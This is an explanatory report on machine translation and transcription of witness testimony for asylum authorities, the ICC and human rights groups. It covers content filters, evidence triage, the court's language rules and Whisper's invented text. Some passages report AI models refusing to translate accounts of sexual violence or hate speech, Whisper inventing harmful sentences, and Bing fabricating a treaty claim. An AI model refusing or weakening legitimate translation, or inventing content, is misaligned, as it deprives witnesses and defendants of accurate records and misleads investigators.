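Google has moved towards that rule. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because it relies on the models' own training. Repeating Tekgürler's experiment would therefore probably produce far fewer blocks, though perhaps more refusals. If a developer switches a filter on and it blocks something, the request fails with an error code that gives the reason. Developers still can't switch off the protections for child safety.

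Developers choose these settings, and an asylum seeker using a translation app built on Gemini can't see or change them. The developer may also misunderstand what a setting does. This version of the filter blocks text according to how probable the harm is, not how severe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher for probability of harm than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might consider the second sentence worse.

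OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has an explicit rule about translation. The models should translate restricted or sensitive text that the user supplies, as long as they don't add forbidden material or refine dangerous details. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so translating it adds little risk, and that many other tools can translate it. The rule would cover most testimony.

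Even under this rule, OpenAI may still block requests at the system level, outside the model, and the Model Spec doesn't cover those blocks. Sexual content involving minors is also an exception. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's summary of the February 2025 version, describes it as the only category in which even translating the user's own text is forbidden. A plain statement that an assault took place shouldn't count as sexual content, but a classifier might treat it as such.

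Neither company's rules show how its current models perform on testimony. Before using a model, a court or asylum authority should therefore test it on accounts of sexual violence, child victims and ethnic hatred in each pair of languages. It can use historical documents and invented statements to avoid exposing anyone's real case.

### Closing the gaps

An authority that uses an outside service should switch off the adjustable filters when translating testimony, save every error code, and ask the company in writing what the service still blocks. Google says it doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model after release, so an authority that keeps to one version can rely on its test for longer.

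Running a model on the authority's own computers avoids the company's external filter, but not the refusals that come from training. Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, refused to translate offensive posts. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), further training on translation examples reduced the model's refusals, and the retrained version never refused in Levantine Arabic, which many Syrians speak.

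Conventional translation software can serve as a backup. According to *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), LLMs often refuse to translate unsafe text, while Google's conventional cloud service typically translates it. The researchers used a classifier to identify the unsafe text, about 5% of their data, and sent all of it to Google's service. A lawyer could also send blocked sentences to a conventional service, though the translation may be poor for languages with little training data.

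For a long statement, a careful procedure would look like this:

1. The program numbers every sentence in the original and keeps the numbers in the translation.
2. If a sentence comes back empty, the program prints "[212: not translated]" in its place instead of moving on.
3. It tries the sentence once more, then sends it to a second system, and records which system translated it.
4. It flags any translation that is unusually short or long for its original, which may reveal a refusal, a summary or an added comment.
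5. Someone who reads both languages translates what is still missing, checks the flagged sentences, and reads every passage about violence whether or not the program flagged it.

Numbering the sentences matters because a count alone can mislead. The English total drops when a translator sensibly joins two sentences, and it stays the same when a refusal message replaces one. A count also can't detect a mistranslation such as "hurt" for "raped".

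Software can detect some refusals and softened translations, but it is unreliable in the languages where it would help most. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a project that translated harmful prompts into many languages to train a safety filter. An English keyword check missed one of the model's refusals because it was in Swahili. A second check, meant to reject softened translations, wrongly rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations. The team switched off that check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

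Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, put sensitive questions to 15 LLMs in 12 languages. They describe complete refusals as easy to detect, but trained a classifier to find evasive or incomplete answers. Their study tested answers to questions rather than translations, but the same applies to translation. A program can find sentences missing from the translation of an Amharic speaker's statement, but someone who reads Amharic still has to check whether the others have been weakened.

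## Automatic translation at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, established by the Rome Statute, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its working languages are English and French, but much of its evidence is in other languages. A bilingual reader can check the translation of a 400-sentence statement in a day or two, but the prosecutor's office received 401,488 files in a single year, probably far more than its translators could read.

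The prosecutor's office has announced plans to use automatic translation in investigations, but the court's rules on language mostly concern the trial. At trial, both sides study a translation and can dispute it. During an investigation, a bad translation may lead staff to set a file aside, and it's possible that nobody will open it again.

### Project Harmony and OTPLink

Karim Khan, then the prosecutor, announced Project Harmony, an overhaul of how his office collects, stores and searches evidence, in February 2023. The European Union has paid part of the cost. The office's partners are Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture, and their joint venture, Avanade.

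*The Use of AI at the ICC*, by the international lawyers McIntyre and Vialle, quotes the office's annual report for 2022. According to the report, the office would work with Microsoft and Accenture to develop tools to "automatically transcribe and translate text from video and audio files". The tools would also help staff quickly filter out irrelevant material and focus on the most useful evidence. Other planned features included recognising faces and searching video for objects and places.

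The office bought much of this ready-made. Thorne (2025), in *Artificial Sanctions*, reports a five-year contract worth $2.5 million for RelativityOne, an American program for reviewing evidence, and $1.2 million for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The office also has a central store called eVault. Public descriptions of the project don't name the translation software.

OTPLink, the part that outsiders see, opened on 24 May 2023 and lets witnesses, governments and organisations send the office potential evidence. In the ICC's launch statement, Khan said that AI would greatly reduce the time needed to review submissions, but he did not mention translation. He also promised a tamper-proof record of how the office collects and handles each file. Such a record helps to show that a recording is unaltered, but not that its translation is correct.

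According to Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court*, the site accepted up to 1,000 files per submission, and its interface was only in English. A witness who couldn't read English therefore needed help to submit files.

Use of OTPLink grew fast. Thorne reports that the office received 10,528 submissions with 44,705 files in OTPLink's first months, from May to October 2023. It classified 99 of the submissions as evidence and sent another 693 for further review. In the following twelve months it received 74,803 submissions, about 200 a day, with 401,488 files. Roughly half of these submissions concerned a country or conflict the office was already examining.

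By late 2026 there was apparently still no public account of how much the office used automatic translation, in which languages, or how accurate it was. The case against former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte gives an idea of the workload. Newswav's *ICC prosecutors want November start for Duterte trial* reports that the prosecution had 13,284 items to review for possible disclosure to the defence. It had also collected 194 more of Duterte's speeches, which were still going through "language review" in Filipino and Cebuano. The report doesn't say whether this review involved software.

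On 4 August 2026, the ICC invited companies to express interest in giving it access to the most advanced AI models (*EOI 135082 AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway*). This is the clearest recent sign of the court's interest in AI, but the notice does not specify which part of the court wanted the models or whether they would be used for translation. The court also reserved the right to cancel.

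### Sorting evidence by rough translation

The plan in the 2022 report is a form of triage, in which software translates everything roughly and people translate only what looks relevant. In outline, it works like this:

1. Speech recognition turns each recording into text in the original language, and translation software turns the text into English.
2. Staff search the English for names, places and words connected with the crimes, or a program scores each file for relevance.
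3. Human translators work on the files that this selects.
4. The other files stay in storage, and nobody reads them unless a later search brings them up.

In a hypothetical case, investigators have 20,000 voice messages from the phones of a militia whose commander is charged with ordering an attack on a village called Sabe. In the local language, *sabe* also means "morning". An analyst searches the English translations for "Sabe", "attack", "burn" and "kill".

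| What the speaker said | Machine translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burn the houses in Sabe. | Burn the houses in the morning. | Found, because of "burn" |
| Tomorrow we clean Sabe. | Tomorrow we clean in the morning. | Missed |
| Nobody is to touch the people of Sabe. | Nobody is to touch the people in the morning. | Missed |

In this militia's slang, to "clean" a village means to drive everyone out, so the second message is evidence of a crime. The third is from the commander and could help acquit him. The software made the same mistake in all three, but a human translator will correct only the first, because nobody sends her the others.

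At 20 messages a day, one translator would need 1,000 working days to translate the whole collection. Suppose that 400 of the messages matter, of which 360 incriminate the commander and 40 help him. Suppose also that the search finds 90% of the incriminating messages but only 60% of the helpful ones. This difference is plausible because the analyst knows the alleged crime and chooses search words to match, whereas a message that helps the defence might be about a broken-down truck or another man's orders.

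| | Incriminating | Helpful to the defence | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 360 | 40 | 19,600 | 20,000 |
| Selected for human translation | 324 | 24 | 1,000 | 1,348 |
| Left in storage | 36 | 16 | 18,600 | 18,652 |

With triage, the translator needs about 67 days instead of 1,000 and finds 348 of the 400 messages that matter. If she spent those 67 days on messages picked at random, she would find only about 27. An office with few translators can therefore do far better with triage than without it, and refusing to use it would not make the investigation fairer.

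But the missed messages are hard to find afterwards. If a bilingual checker reads 500 of the stored messages at random, she has about a 65% chance of seeing none of the 16 that help the defence. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would have to read roughly 3,200. Finding none in a small sample therefore proves very little, particularly when the evidence is rare.

Failing to notice evidence that helps the defence is also a legal problem. Article 54(1) of the Rome Statute, as the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Bosco Ntaganda* (2016) quotes it, requires the prosecutor to "investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally". Under Article 67(2), the prosecutor must disclose evidence that he or she "believes" tends to show the innocence of the accused. A prosecutor who has seen only "Nobody is to touch the people in the morning" has no such belief and could leave the message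 in storage in good faith. The defence would not know to ask for it.

Some of the remedies take little effort. Native speakers can list local place names, nicknames and slang before the search begins, and staff can search the original text as well as the English. A second translation program may correctly translate words that the first got wrong. The software should also mark files it could not translate, since an AI model's content filter might return nothing for a graphic message, and a search of the translation would then miss it.

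The most effective remedy would be to let defence lawyers use the same software to search the stored files for mentions of the truck and for the other man's orders. The prosecution could not hand over everything, because some files would identify witnesses who need protection. But a militia's messages are less sensitive than a victim's statement, so judges could decide on access by type of file.

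### The court's rules on language and evidence

Five provisions largely determine what the court could do with a machine translation. The articles are from the Rome Statute, and the others are from the Rules of Procedure and Evidence and the judges' own Regulations of the Court.

| Provision | What it requires, in short |
|---|---|
| Article 67(1)(f) | The accused gets, free of charge, a competent interpreter and the translations that fairness requires |
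| Rule 76(3) | The prosecutor provides the statements of prosecution witnesses in the original and in a language the accused fully understands and speaks |
| Regulation 39(1) | Material filed with the court is in English or French or has a translation, unless the judges allow otherwise |
| Article 69(4) | In ruling on relevance or admissibility, judges consider how much the evidence proves and whether it would harm a fair trial |
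| Article 69(7) | Judges exclude evidence obtained by violating the Statute or human rights if its reliability is in substantial doubt or it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings |

None of these provisions mentions software or requires a particular kind of person to make a written translation. The "competent interpreter" in Article 67(1)(f) is most naturally read as a human being, as in the EU's asylum rules. The same article guarantees translations without specifying who makes them, so a prosecutor could argue that a good machine translation is enough.

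That argument would be weak for anything important. Under Article 67(1)(f), the standard for translations is fairness, and the accused can hardly prepare a defence from a text that may have changed "Sabe" to "morning". Rule 76(3) is a partial safeguard because it also requires the original, so a defence lawyer can have a suspicious sentence checked.

The right to language help extends beyond evidence. According to an ICC appeal ruling, Abd-Al-Rahman, a suspect from Darfur, asked the judges in 2020 to order interpretation and translation so that he could talk to his lawyers and prepare his defence. Machine translation could help here, for example by letting a defendant read routine letters from his lawyers, as long as the system kept them confidential.

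### Which statements the accused must be able to read

Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, asked in 2015 for copies of all statements by the witnesses the prosecution planned to call, including any that dealt only with their security. The trial judges refused, holding that Rule 76 covered only statements that witnesses made when questioned about their knowledge of the case.

In May 2016 the ICC's appeals judges upheld that decision. They acknowledged that the limit did not appear in the text of Rule 76(1), which requires the prosecutor to hand over "any prior statements" by the witnesses. But they read the rule together with the court's other rules on disclosure, and translation was one of their main reasons for upholding the limit. Everything that falls under Rule 76 has to be available in the accused's language. On Ntaganda's reading, the prosecution would have had to translate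 papers that mattered only to a witness's credibility, and even some unrelated to the case.

If a witness tells an investigator that soldiers burned down her house, the accused must receive that statement in the original and in a language he fully understands. If she later telephones to ask whether the court will pay for her to move to another city, the prosecution doesn't have to translate a note of the call as a matter of course. The prosecution must still disclose the note if its contents could affect her credibility or are material to preparing the defence. If the accused can't read the note, he can ask the judges to order a translation under Article 67(1)(f).

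Ntaganda objected that only the defence could judge what might damage a witness's credibility, and that prosecutors would overlook things. The judges replied that the rules already leave such assessments to the prosecutor, and that Ntaganda had not shown any actual harm. His objection is stronger when prosecutors rely on a software search for the first reading, because they may never see an important note, whereas a prosecutor who misjudges a note has at least read it.

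The judges' concern about the burden of translation is also less compelling now. The prosecution could give the accused rough machine translations of the remaining material at little cost, and he could then request human translations of the pages that matter. This would be an improvement, because under the 2016 ruling he may otherwise receive none of that material in his own language. Machine translation would be a bad way to supply the Rule 76 statements, however, because defence lawyers search them for contradictions when preparing to cross-examine witnesses.

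The appeals judges did not decide whether Rule 76 covers the whole of a statement that mixes knowledge of the case with other matters. They also did not decide how the rule applies to statements given to bodies other than the prosecution, such as the human rights groups that often interview witnesses first.

Prosecutors have resisted full translation in other cases too. According to an ICC (2014) ruling in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba and others, the prosecution argued that disclosing a whole intercepted telephone call for completeness should not create a duty to translate all of it when only a small part was important. It added that the suspects understood the languages they had been speaking. Translating only the important part saves translators a lot of work, but the rest of a conversation can show that a threat was a joke or that an apparent code word was meant literally. A machine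 translation of the whole call, marked as a draft, would let everyone judge whether the selected part was misleading.

### The untranslated recordings in Yekatom and Ngaïssona

The most detailed of these rulings on untranslated evidence comes from the trial of Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, who faced charges over militia violence in the Central African Republic. In August 2023 the prosecution asked to submit a large set of recordings from a witness known as P-1819. It asked to submit them "from the bar table", meaning directly to the judges, without a witness presenting each one in court. Many of the recordings had no translation.

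The ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution's Request to Submit Audio-Visual Items Without Translations* (2023), of 23 October, deals with several groups of recordings.

| Recordings | Number | The prosecution's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech inaudible or barely audible | 20 | Only the pictures matter | The judges would not count the lack of a translation against them |
| Audible speech in Sango | 11 | The words are irrelevant to the charges | The judges ordered translations of three |
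| No spoken words | 35 | Nothing to translate | The judges postponed the question |
| Transcripts or translations still to come | 119 | They would follow | The prosecution had disclosed 13, and the judges set a deadline for the other 106 |

The formal request under Regulation 39(1) covered the 31 recordings in the first two groups. The prosecution said that it would rely only on what the recordings showed, and that both accused knew Sango, the language spoken in the 11 audible ones. Yekatom's lawyers, supported by Ngaïssona's, did not oppose the request, provided that nobody relied on the sound.

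The judges nevertheless reviewed the 11 recordings, whose speech the prosecution had classed as irrelevant, and decided that three needed transcripts or translations. They did not explain why they chose those three. Eleven recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a good reason to have someone outside the prosecution review what it has set aside.

The main dispute was about the missing translations. Yekatom's lawyers wanted the judges to reject the recordings. They pointed out that the prosecution had had the videos for six years and that P-1819 had been on its witness list for three. They also argued that the prosecution's descriptions were often too thin for the defence to prepare a response, and that they would have to analyse everything again once the translations arrived. The prosecution answered that it was not required to provide translations with the original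 recordings on its list of evidence.

The judges accepted that a translation could come later than the list, but a party that wants to rely on the words spoken in a recording has to supply the translation by the time it asks to submit the recording. They called the prosecution's failure to explain the delay unsatisfactory but did not exclude the recordings. They gave the prosecution until 17 November to disclose the translations and the defence until 1 December to respond.

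This was a reasonable compromise, though it left the defence two weeks to deal with translations that the prosecution could have commissioned years earlier. Software might have prevented much of the trouble. With a rough machine translation of every video in, say, 2020, both sides could have seen which ones translators should work on first. It is uncertain how rough those translations would have been, since Sango has little digital text to train on and speech recognition is harder on outdoor recordings than on clear studio speech.

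Under the ruling, when the judges recognise a recording as formally submitted, any translation that the party has properly disclosed is automatically submitted with it. This is convenient when a professional made the translation, but an English text produced by software could enter the case record without anyone pointing out its origin. The judges could prevent this by requiring every translation to name the translator or program and the person who checked it.

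### How a challenge to machine translation might go

Neither the ICC nor any other international tribunal seems to have published a ruling on machine translation of evidence. The Yekatom decision concerns missing translations, and the Ntaganda judgment concerns which documents need to be translated. National courts have ruled on Google Translate, mainly in cases about police searches, but their decisions don't bind the ICC.

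If the prosecution offered the message "Burn the houses in Sabe" with only a machine translation, Article 69(4) would be the natural basis for an objection. The recording would be relevant whatever the quality of the English, so the judges would have little reason to exclude it. But they could refuse to rely on the translation until a qualified person had confirmed it. If a phrase decided the case, they could print the original words in the judgment, as the Akayesu judges did.

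McIntyre and Vialle suggest a more ambitious objection under Article 69(7). Technology companies have trained AI on huge amounts of personal data from the internet, which McIntyre and Vialle believe often violated people's privacy. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that evidence produced with such AI was obtained through a violation of human rights.

The judges' reasoning in the case of Al Hassan, a suspect from Mali, gives this argument some support. His lawyers wanted to exclude statements he gave to ICC prosecutors while the Malian authorities were holding him and, according to the lawyers, torturing him. The judges held that Article 69(7) can cover violations by people outside the prosecutor's office. But the violation must have a causal link to the gathering of the evidence, and it must also make the evidence seriously unreliable or damage the integrity of the trial.

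For a translation, the link is weak, because the militia recorded its own messages and the training of a language model played no part in that. The argument is slightly stronger when the software found the message during triage, because it then helped to gather the evidence. Even so, using a model trained on other people's blog posts is far less serious than torture, and judges seem unlikely to exclude a genuine order to burn houses on that ground. An objection that the translation is wrong would be much more likely to succeed.

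McIntyre and Vialle argue more convincingly that if the prosecution doesn't disclose how an AI tool reached its result, the defence can't contest it properly. This threatens both the defence's right to challenge the evidence and the principle that the two sides should have comparable means. They also found no data protection framework on the court's website. When they asked Microsoft's Bing, it generated the claim that the ICC had signed a European data protection convention in June 2023 and ratified it eight days later. They found no evidence for this and concluded that the claim was probably fabricated.

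The defence can test a machine translation by giving the original to a human translator. For most defence teams, access to the original and money for a translator are more useful than the model's code. Disclosing the model's inner workings would not help much, because nobody can fully explain why a translation model chose a particular word.

### What the defence can afford

The prosecution and defence differ most in funding. The prosecutor's office requested €63.8 million in the *Proposed Programme Budget for 2026 of the International Criminal Court* (2025), which covers analysts as well as lawyers. In *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court*, de Arcos Tejerizo (2023) argues that digital evidence requires so much expertise that it may widen the gap between the two sides. Automatic translation could widen the gap further if only the prosecution has it. If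 both sides have it, the gap could narrow, because a small team with thousands of documents in an unfamiliar language may gain more from it than a large office with its own translators.

To shorten trials, according to the same budget document, the prosecution is relying more on documents and digital material and less on witnesses in court. This makes translation more important. An interpreter can ask a live witness what she meant by a word, as one did with *kubarongora* at Akayesu's trial, but can't question someone speaking in a video.

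The International Criminal Court Bar Association (ICCBA), which represents lawyers for defendants and victims, set out its views on AI in a non-binding *Position Paper* in May 2025. Its AI working group wrote the paper in response to a draft prosecution policy on cybercrime. The group accepts AI as an assistant to prosecutors, judges and lawyers but not as a substitute for their decisions. It wants the prosecution to disclose the algorithms it uses to select evidence, and the Registry, the court's administration, to give all sides equal access to the relevant tools. It also proposes a protocol or board to vet partnerships with companies such as Microsoft.

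The working group is more open to machine translation than the interpreters' associations are. It supports neural machine translation to make court materials available in more languages, and real-time translation of proceedings. But it also states that "black box" algorithms are incompatible with judicial accountability, and a neural translation model is a black box. These positions are consistent only if what is acceptable depends on how the translation is used. A defendant may go to prison because of a clumsily translated sentence, whereas someone reading a machine-translated press release about a trial will rarely be harmed by one.

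The group's most useful proposal for triage is to disclose the algorithms used to select evidence, though "algorithms" is too vague. In the Sabe case, the defence would need the name and version of the translation software, the words the analyst searched for, the number of files left in storage, and the results of any checks on those files. Prosecutors may object that disclosing their search terms would reveal their strategy. They could give the terms to the judges instead, or disclose them after the defence has the main evidence, when the terms would reveal less.

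The ICCBA is also teaching defence teams to use the technology. The ICCBA's *The Ethics of Using Artificial Intelligence in International Criminal Law* (2026) announced an online session on fairness, risk and responsibility for 28 May, free for active defence teams. An in-person practical session on tools was to follow in September, in The Hague or elsewhere.

The Duterte case shows how a dispute over checking evidence might unfold. His lawyers asked for expert reports on digital evidence. The prosecution replied that extra requirements for every item would be burdensome and could delay the trial, according to VERA Files' *ICC prosecution opposes Duterte defense bid to require expert reports*. By 3 September 2026, the prosecution had disclosed more than 25,000 items and the judges had not ruled on the request.

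An expert report on every machine translation would be equally impractical. A human translation of the passages that matter would usually be enough, as with a disputed letter in an asylum appeal.

Human language staff are also scarce at the ICC. The prosecution wanted Duterte's trial to begin in November 2026, but the Registry warned that Filipino and Cebuano interpreters would not be available before January 2027, according to The Manila Times' *ICC Registry warns deployment of Filipino, Cebuano interpreters in Duterte trial* (2026). A two-month delay harms a defendant in custody and the victims, but as in asylum cases, a bad translation of testimony can do more harm than the wait.

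### American software and American sanctions

Project Harmony has made the court dependent on companies that the United States government can order to stop serving some of the court's officials. On 6 February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Khan by executive order, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Later that year the administration also sanctioned both deputy prosecutors and eight judges. American companies may not provide services to anyone under these sanctions, and violations can lead to fines or up to 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on Justice Info.

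Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president denied that the company had cut off services to the ICC. The sanctions applied to individuals, not the whole court, and Microsoft continued to work with it.

The risk to evidence is greater than the risk to email. Thorne reports that before the order, court staff had said that they "essentially store all of our evidence in the cloud" and that losing Azure would paralyse investigations. Staff later made backups, but Thorne points out that a backup would save the files and not the AI tools for working through them. If those tools did the rough translation, the office would have hundreds of thousands of files and far fewer ways to find out what was in them.

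Khan's removal has not solved the problem. The ICC's member states ended his mandate on 24 July 2026, after finding that he had committed serious misconduct. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, notes that the two deputy prosecutors continue to run the office until the members elect a successor. The United States sanctioned both deputies in 2025.

The court confirmed on 31 October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a German public company. heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* describes this as a change to the software on staff workstations. The change covers letters and spreadsheets. Moving the evidence system is a much larger job. In the 2026 Justice Info article, Thorne said the ICC was still working with Microsoft and that it was unclear how far the switch had progressed. Anderson (2026), in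 *US sanctions*, was still asking him in late September how the court was dealing with its dependence.

Thorne has suggested that the court borrow a friendly government's system, such as Hansken, the Dutch platform for digital evidence, and keep a simpler fallback that relies more on people. For translation, the court could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, as an asylum authority might do for confidentiality. No foreign government could switch the model off, but the court would have to test it in languages such as Sango and Cebuano before relying on it.

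The notice of August 2026 suggests a different approach, using an AI gateway and a router. An AI gateway gives a customer access to models from several companies through a single connection, and a router chooses which model answers each request. If one company withdrew, the court could switch to another in minutes. But many of the leading models are American, and the company that runs the gateway could also come under pressure.

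A router would also complicate any later dispute about a translation. It might send the first half of an interview to one company's model and the second half to another's, and the two might translate the same nickname or rank differently. A reader could then mistake one man for two. The court would have to use a single model for each interview and record the model's name and version beside the translation.

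## Human rights groups: from recorded interview to evidence file

Human rights groups often reach witnesses long before official investigators do, and what they collect may later come before the ICC or a national court. Few of them can afford translators for every language they encounter, so translation software could help them a great deal. But a program first has to transcribe the recorded interview, and if it adds a sentence that the witness never spoke, even a perfect translation will include it.

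### The tools that groups use

HURIDOCS, a nonprofit that builds software for human rights work, makes Uwazi, an open-source platform for storing and searching collections of documents. HURIDOCS (2026) lists "on the fly" translation and a classifier that assigns each text to topics among Uwazi's machine learning features. It claims that the tools make classifying and analysing information up to ten times faster. HURIDOCS used a 2019 grant from Google to develop ways of extracting information from victims' testimonies, laws and court decisions.

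These features suit a group with thousands of written statements in several languages. But a mistranslation can hide a file, as with the invented militia messages about Sabe. If a statement that soldiers took a man away is translated as the man "leaving" with them, his case may never appear under enforced disappearances.

Mnemonic, which preserves digital evidence, works mainly with material that is already online. In LawPod's *Nataliia Gladkova On The Ukrainian Archive*, the manager of Mnemonic's Ukrainian Archive says it holds more than 7.6 million records, mostly from the messaging service Telegram. AI helps analyse the records.

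Other projects record people directly. In March 2022, institutions in Luxembourg, Poland, Ukraine and Britain began collecting audio testimonies about the Russian invasion. According to *Insights into the launching of the U-CORE project*, they started by agreeing on a consent procedure and a list of questions. Witnesses of War, an archive that grew out of a news outlet, publishes original audio alongside full transcripts because text can't convey a person's voice and intonation.

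CLARIN-UK's *Using Holocaust Testimonies as Research Data* recommends several programs for turning such recordings into text, including Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, and Pyannote, which identifies who is speaking when. Without speaker labels, a transcript of an interpreted interview might attribute the interpreter's words to the witness. One commercial service based on Whisper can transcribe a two-hour interview in five to ten minutes.

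A careful group could combine these tools as follows. This is a model, not the procedure of any one organisation:

1. Staff copy the recording to an encrypted drive and compute its hash value, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They then work only on a copy.
2. One program separates the voices, and another transcribes the witness in her own language.
3. Someone who speaks her language listens to the recording and corrects the transcript.
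4. Translation software produces an English draft, and a bilingual person compares it with the corrected transcript.
5. Staff store both texts in a database such as Uwazi, with the times at which each passage occurs in the recording, and note which programs and people worked on them.

A busy group might not listen to the recording and only compare the English translation with the transcript. That comparison can't reveal a sentence the transcription software invented, because the sentence is in both. Whisper can also turn foreign speech directly into English text, which is even faster but leaves no transcript in the witness's own language.

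### Sentences that nobody spoke

A program like Whisper produces text one token at a time, as translation software does, but from sound. During silence or a burst of noise, it may continue the transcript based mainly on its own earlier output and patterns learned in training, because the audio provides little information.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened. The study used English interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments, averaging ten seconds each, and ran them through Whisper in April and again in May 2023. They looked for segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than a human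 transcript, and checked these by hand.

The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and 38% of these included harmful content. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the 312, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and phrases typical of video presenters or links to websites in 8%.

Some of the text Whisper invents would do serious damage in a war crimes file. One speaker described being cared for by three men. Whisper named two of the men, made the speaker's uncle the leader of "the related units", and added, "So I was able to command the inmates." A prosecutor who read this in a former prisoner's statement might start treating a witness as a suspect. When another speaker described a father trying to rescue a cat from a tree, Whisper added that "the others sat next to her and fondled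 her".

At these rates, an hour of speech would contain four or five invented passages, about two of them harmful. The true rate may have been higher, because the researchers' method would miss an invention that came out the same both times. But the figures describe Whisper as it was in early 2023, and many of the speakers had a speech difficulty. Inventions were more common for people who paused longer. Survivors also fall silent, cry or search for words, so transcripts of their interviews may contain more inventions too, although the researchers did not test this.

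The usual measure of accuracy in speech recognition can hide the problem. It is the word error rate:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Suppose the program transcribes all 6,000 words of an interview correctly but adds the nine-word sentence about fondling. Its error rate is 0.15%, which is very low. If it instead misspelled one village's name 60 times, its error rate would be 1%, nearly seven times as high, though a reader could correct the spelling in a minute. The formula doesn't work for a recording of silence, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

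### Tests since 2023

Later researchers have therefore tested programs on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that the type and length of a sound affected how often Whisper invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), summarizing the results, reports that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of the recordings.

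Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found a much higher rate of invented text for the same version of Whisper, probably because they used different sounds. They also found that Whisper's internal numbers differ in a recognisable way when it is about to invent text, and that adjusting them during transcription removed most of the inventions. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that several newer programs also produced text when given noise.

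| Test | Program | Recordings without speech that produced text |
|---|---|---|
| *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations* | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3, adjusted | 27.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper small | 72.6% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper small, adjusted | 14.1% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% |
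| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Seed-ASR | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Funasr-ASR | 29.3% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | The researchers' own model | 4.5% |

These percentages are not error rates for interviews, which consist mostly of speech. Much of the invented text, such as subtitle phrases, applause markers and animal noises, is easy to recognise. Inventions during speech are harder to catch in testimony than *Calm-Whisper* (2025) suggests. The paper, whose method reduced inventions on non-speech audio by more than 80%, argues that reviewers can usually spot and remove those that occur during speech. But Whisper also tends to fill silence with acknowledgments. If an interviewer asks whether the villagers fired first and the witness says nothing, a transcript that reads "Yes" would look normal.

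Improvements in newer programs may reach human rights groups slowly. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) observes that Whisper is the program people use, regardless of leaderboard rankings, and that other programs were trained on its transcripts and may share its faults. One cheap precaution is to run each recording twice and compare the results, as Koenecke and colleagues did. Another is to use a program that detects speech and transcribe only those parts, although it may discard a whispered sentence.

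Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem in languages with little training data. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) notes that one wrong accent mark can change a word's meaning in Fongbe, a language of Benin. Many witnesses also switch languages mid-sentence, and *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) found limited evidence that common transcription tools can handle this. It describes automatic transcripts in such languages as first drafts for speakers to correct.

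*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes an open-source system for more than 1,600 languages, many of which earlier programs did not cover, but coverage doesn't guarantee quality. Its developers inspected their speech collection in depth for 279 languages and found that accurate transcription became harder the further removed the transcriber was from the original speaker. A group should therefore look for a checker from the witness's own region whom the witness trusts.

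When nobody has time to correct a whole transcript, a time-coded summary may be a better choice. Oral historians in New Zealand often index the people and places mentioned in a recording instead of transcribing it. An investigator can use such an index to find the relevant minute and have a translator listen to it.

### What Eurojust and the Berkeley Protocol ask for

In September 2022, Eurojust, the EU's agency for criminal justice cooperation, and the ICC prosecutor's office issued guidelines for human rights groups, *Documenting international crimes and human rights violations for accountability purposes* (Eurojust, 2022). The guidelines advise groups, as a general principle, not to make audio or video recordings of a person's account, and never to have the person sign a witness statement.

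Witnesses should ideally give only one detailed interview, to official investigators, because repeated questioning can traumatise them again and produce inconsistent accounts. A human rights group that needs an account for its own work should ask for a general outline, write a summary in the third person, and read it back so that the person can correct serious mistakes. It should generally not question children or traumatised people at all.

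This advice conflicts with the need to check translations, because without a recording nobody can later find out whether the interpreter changed something. The third-person summary helps a little because it makes clear that the words are the note-taker's, whereas the Finnish asylum record presented the interpreter's words as the applicant's own. But a defence lawyer may still look for contradictions between the summary and later testimony.

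Whether a group should record an interview probably depends on how likely a proper investigation is. If investigators are already working on the case, a second detailed account would mostly create risks. But if no court is willing to act and the witness is old or ill, a recording may be the only evidence of her account that survives. Eurojust allows for such recordings, and its advice on making them includes getting consent, announcing who is present and in what role, and noting any interruptions.

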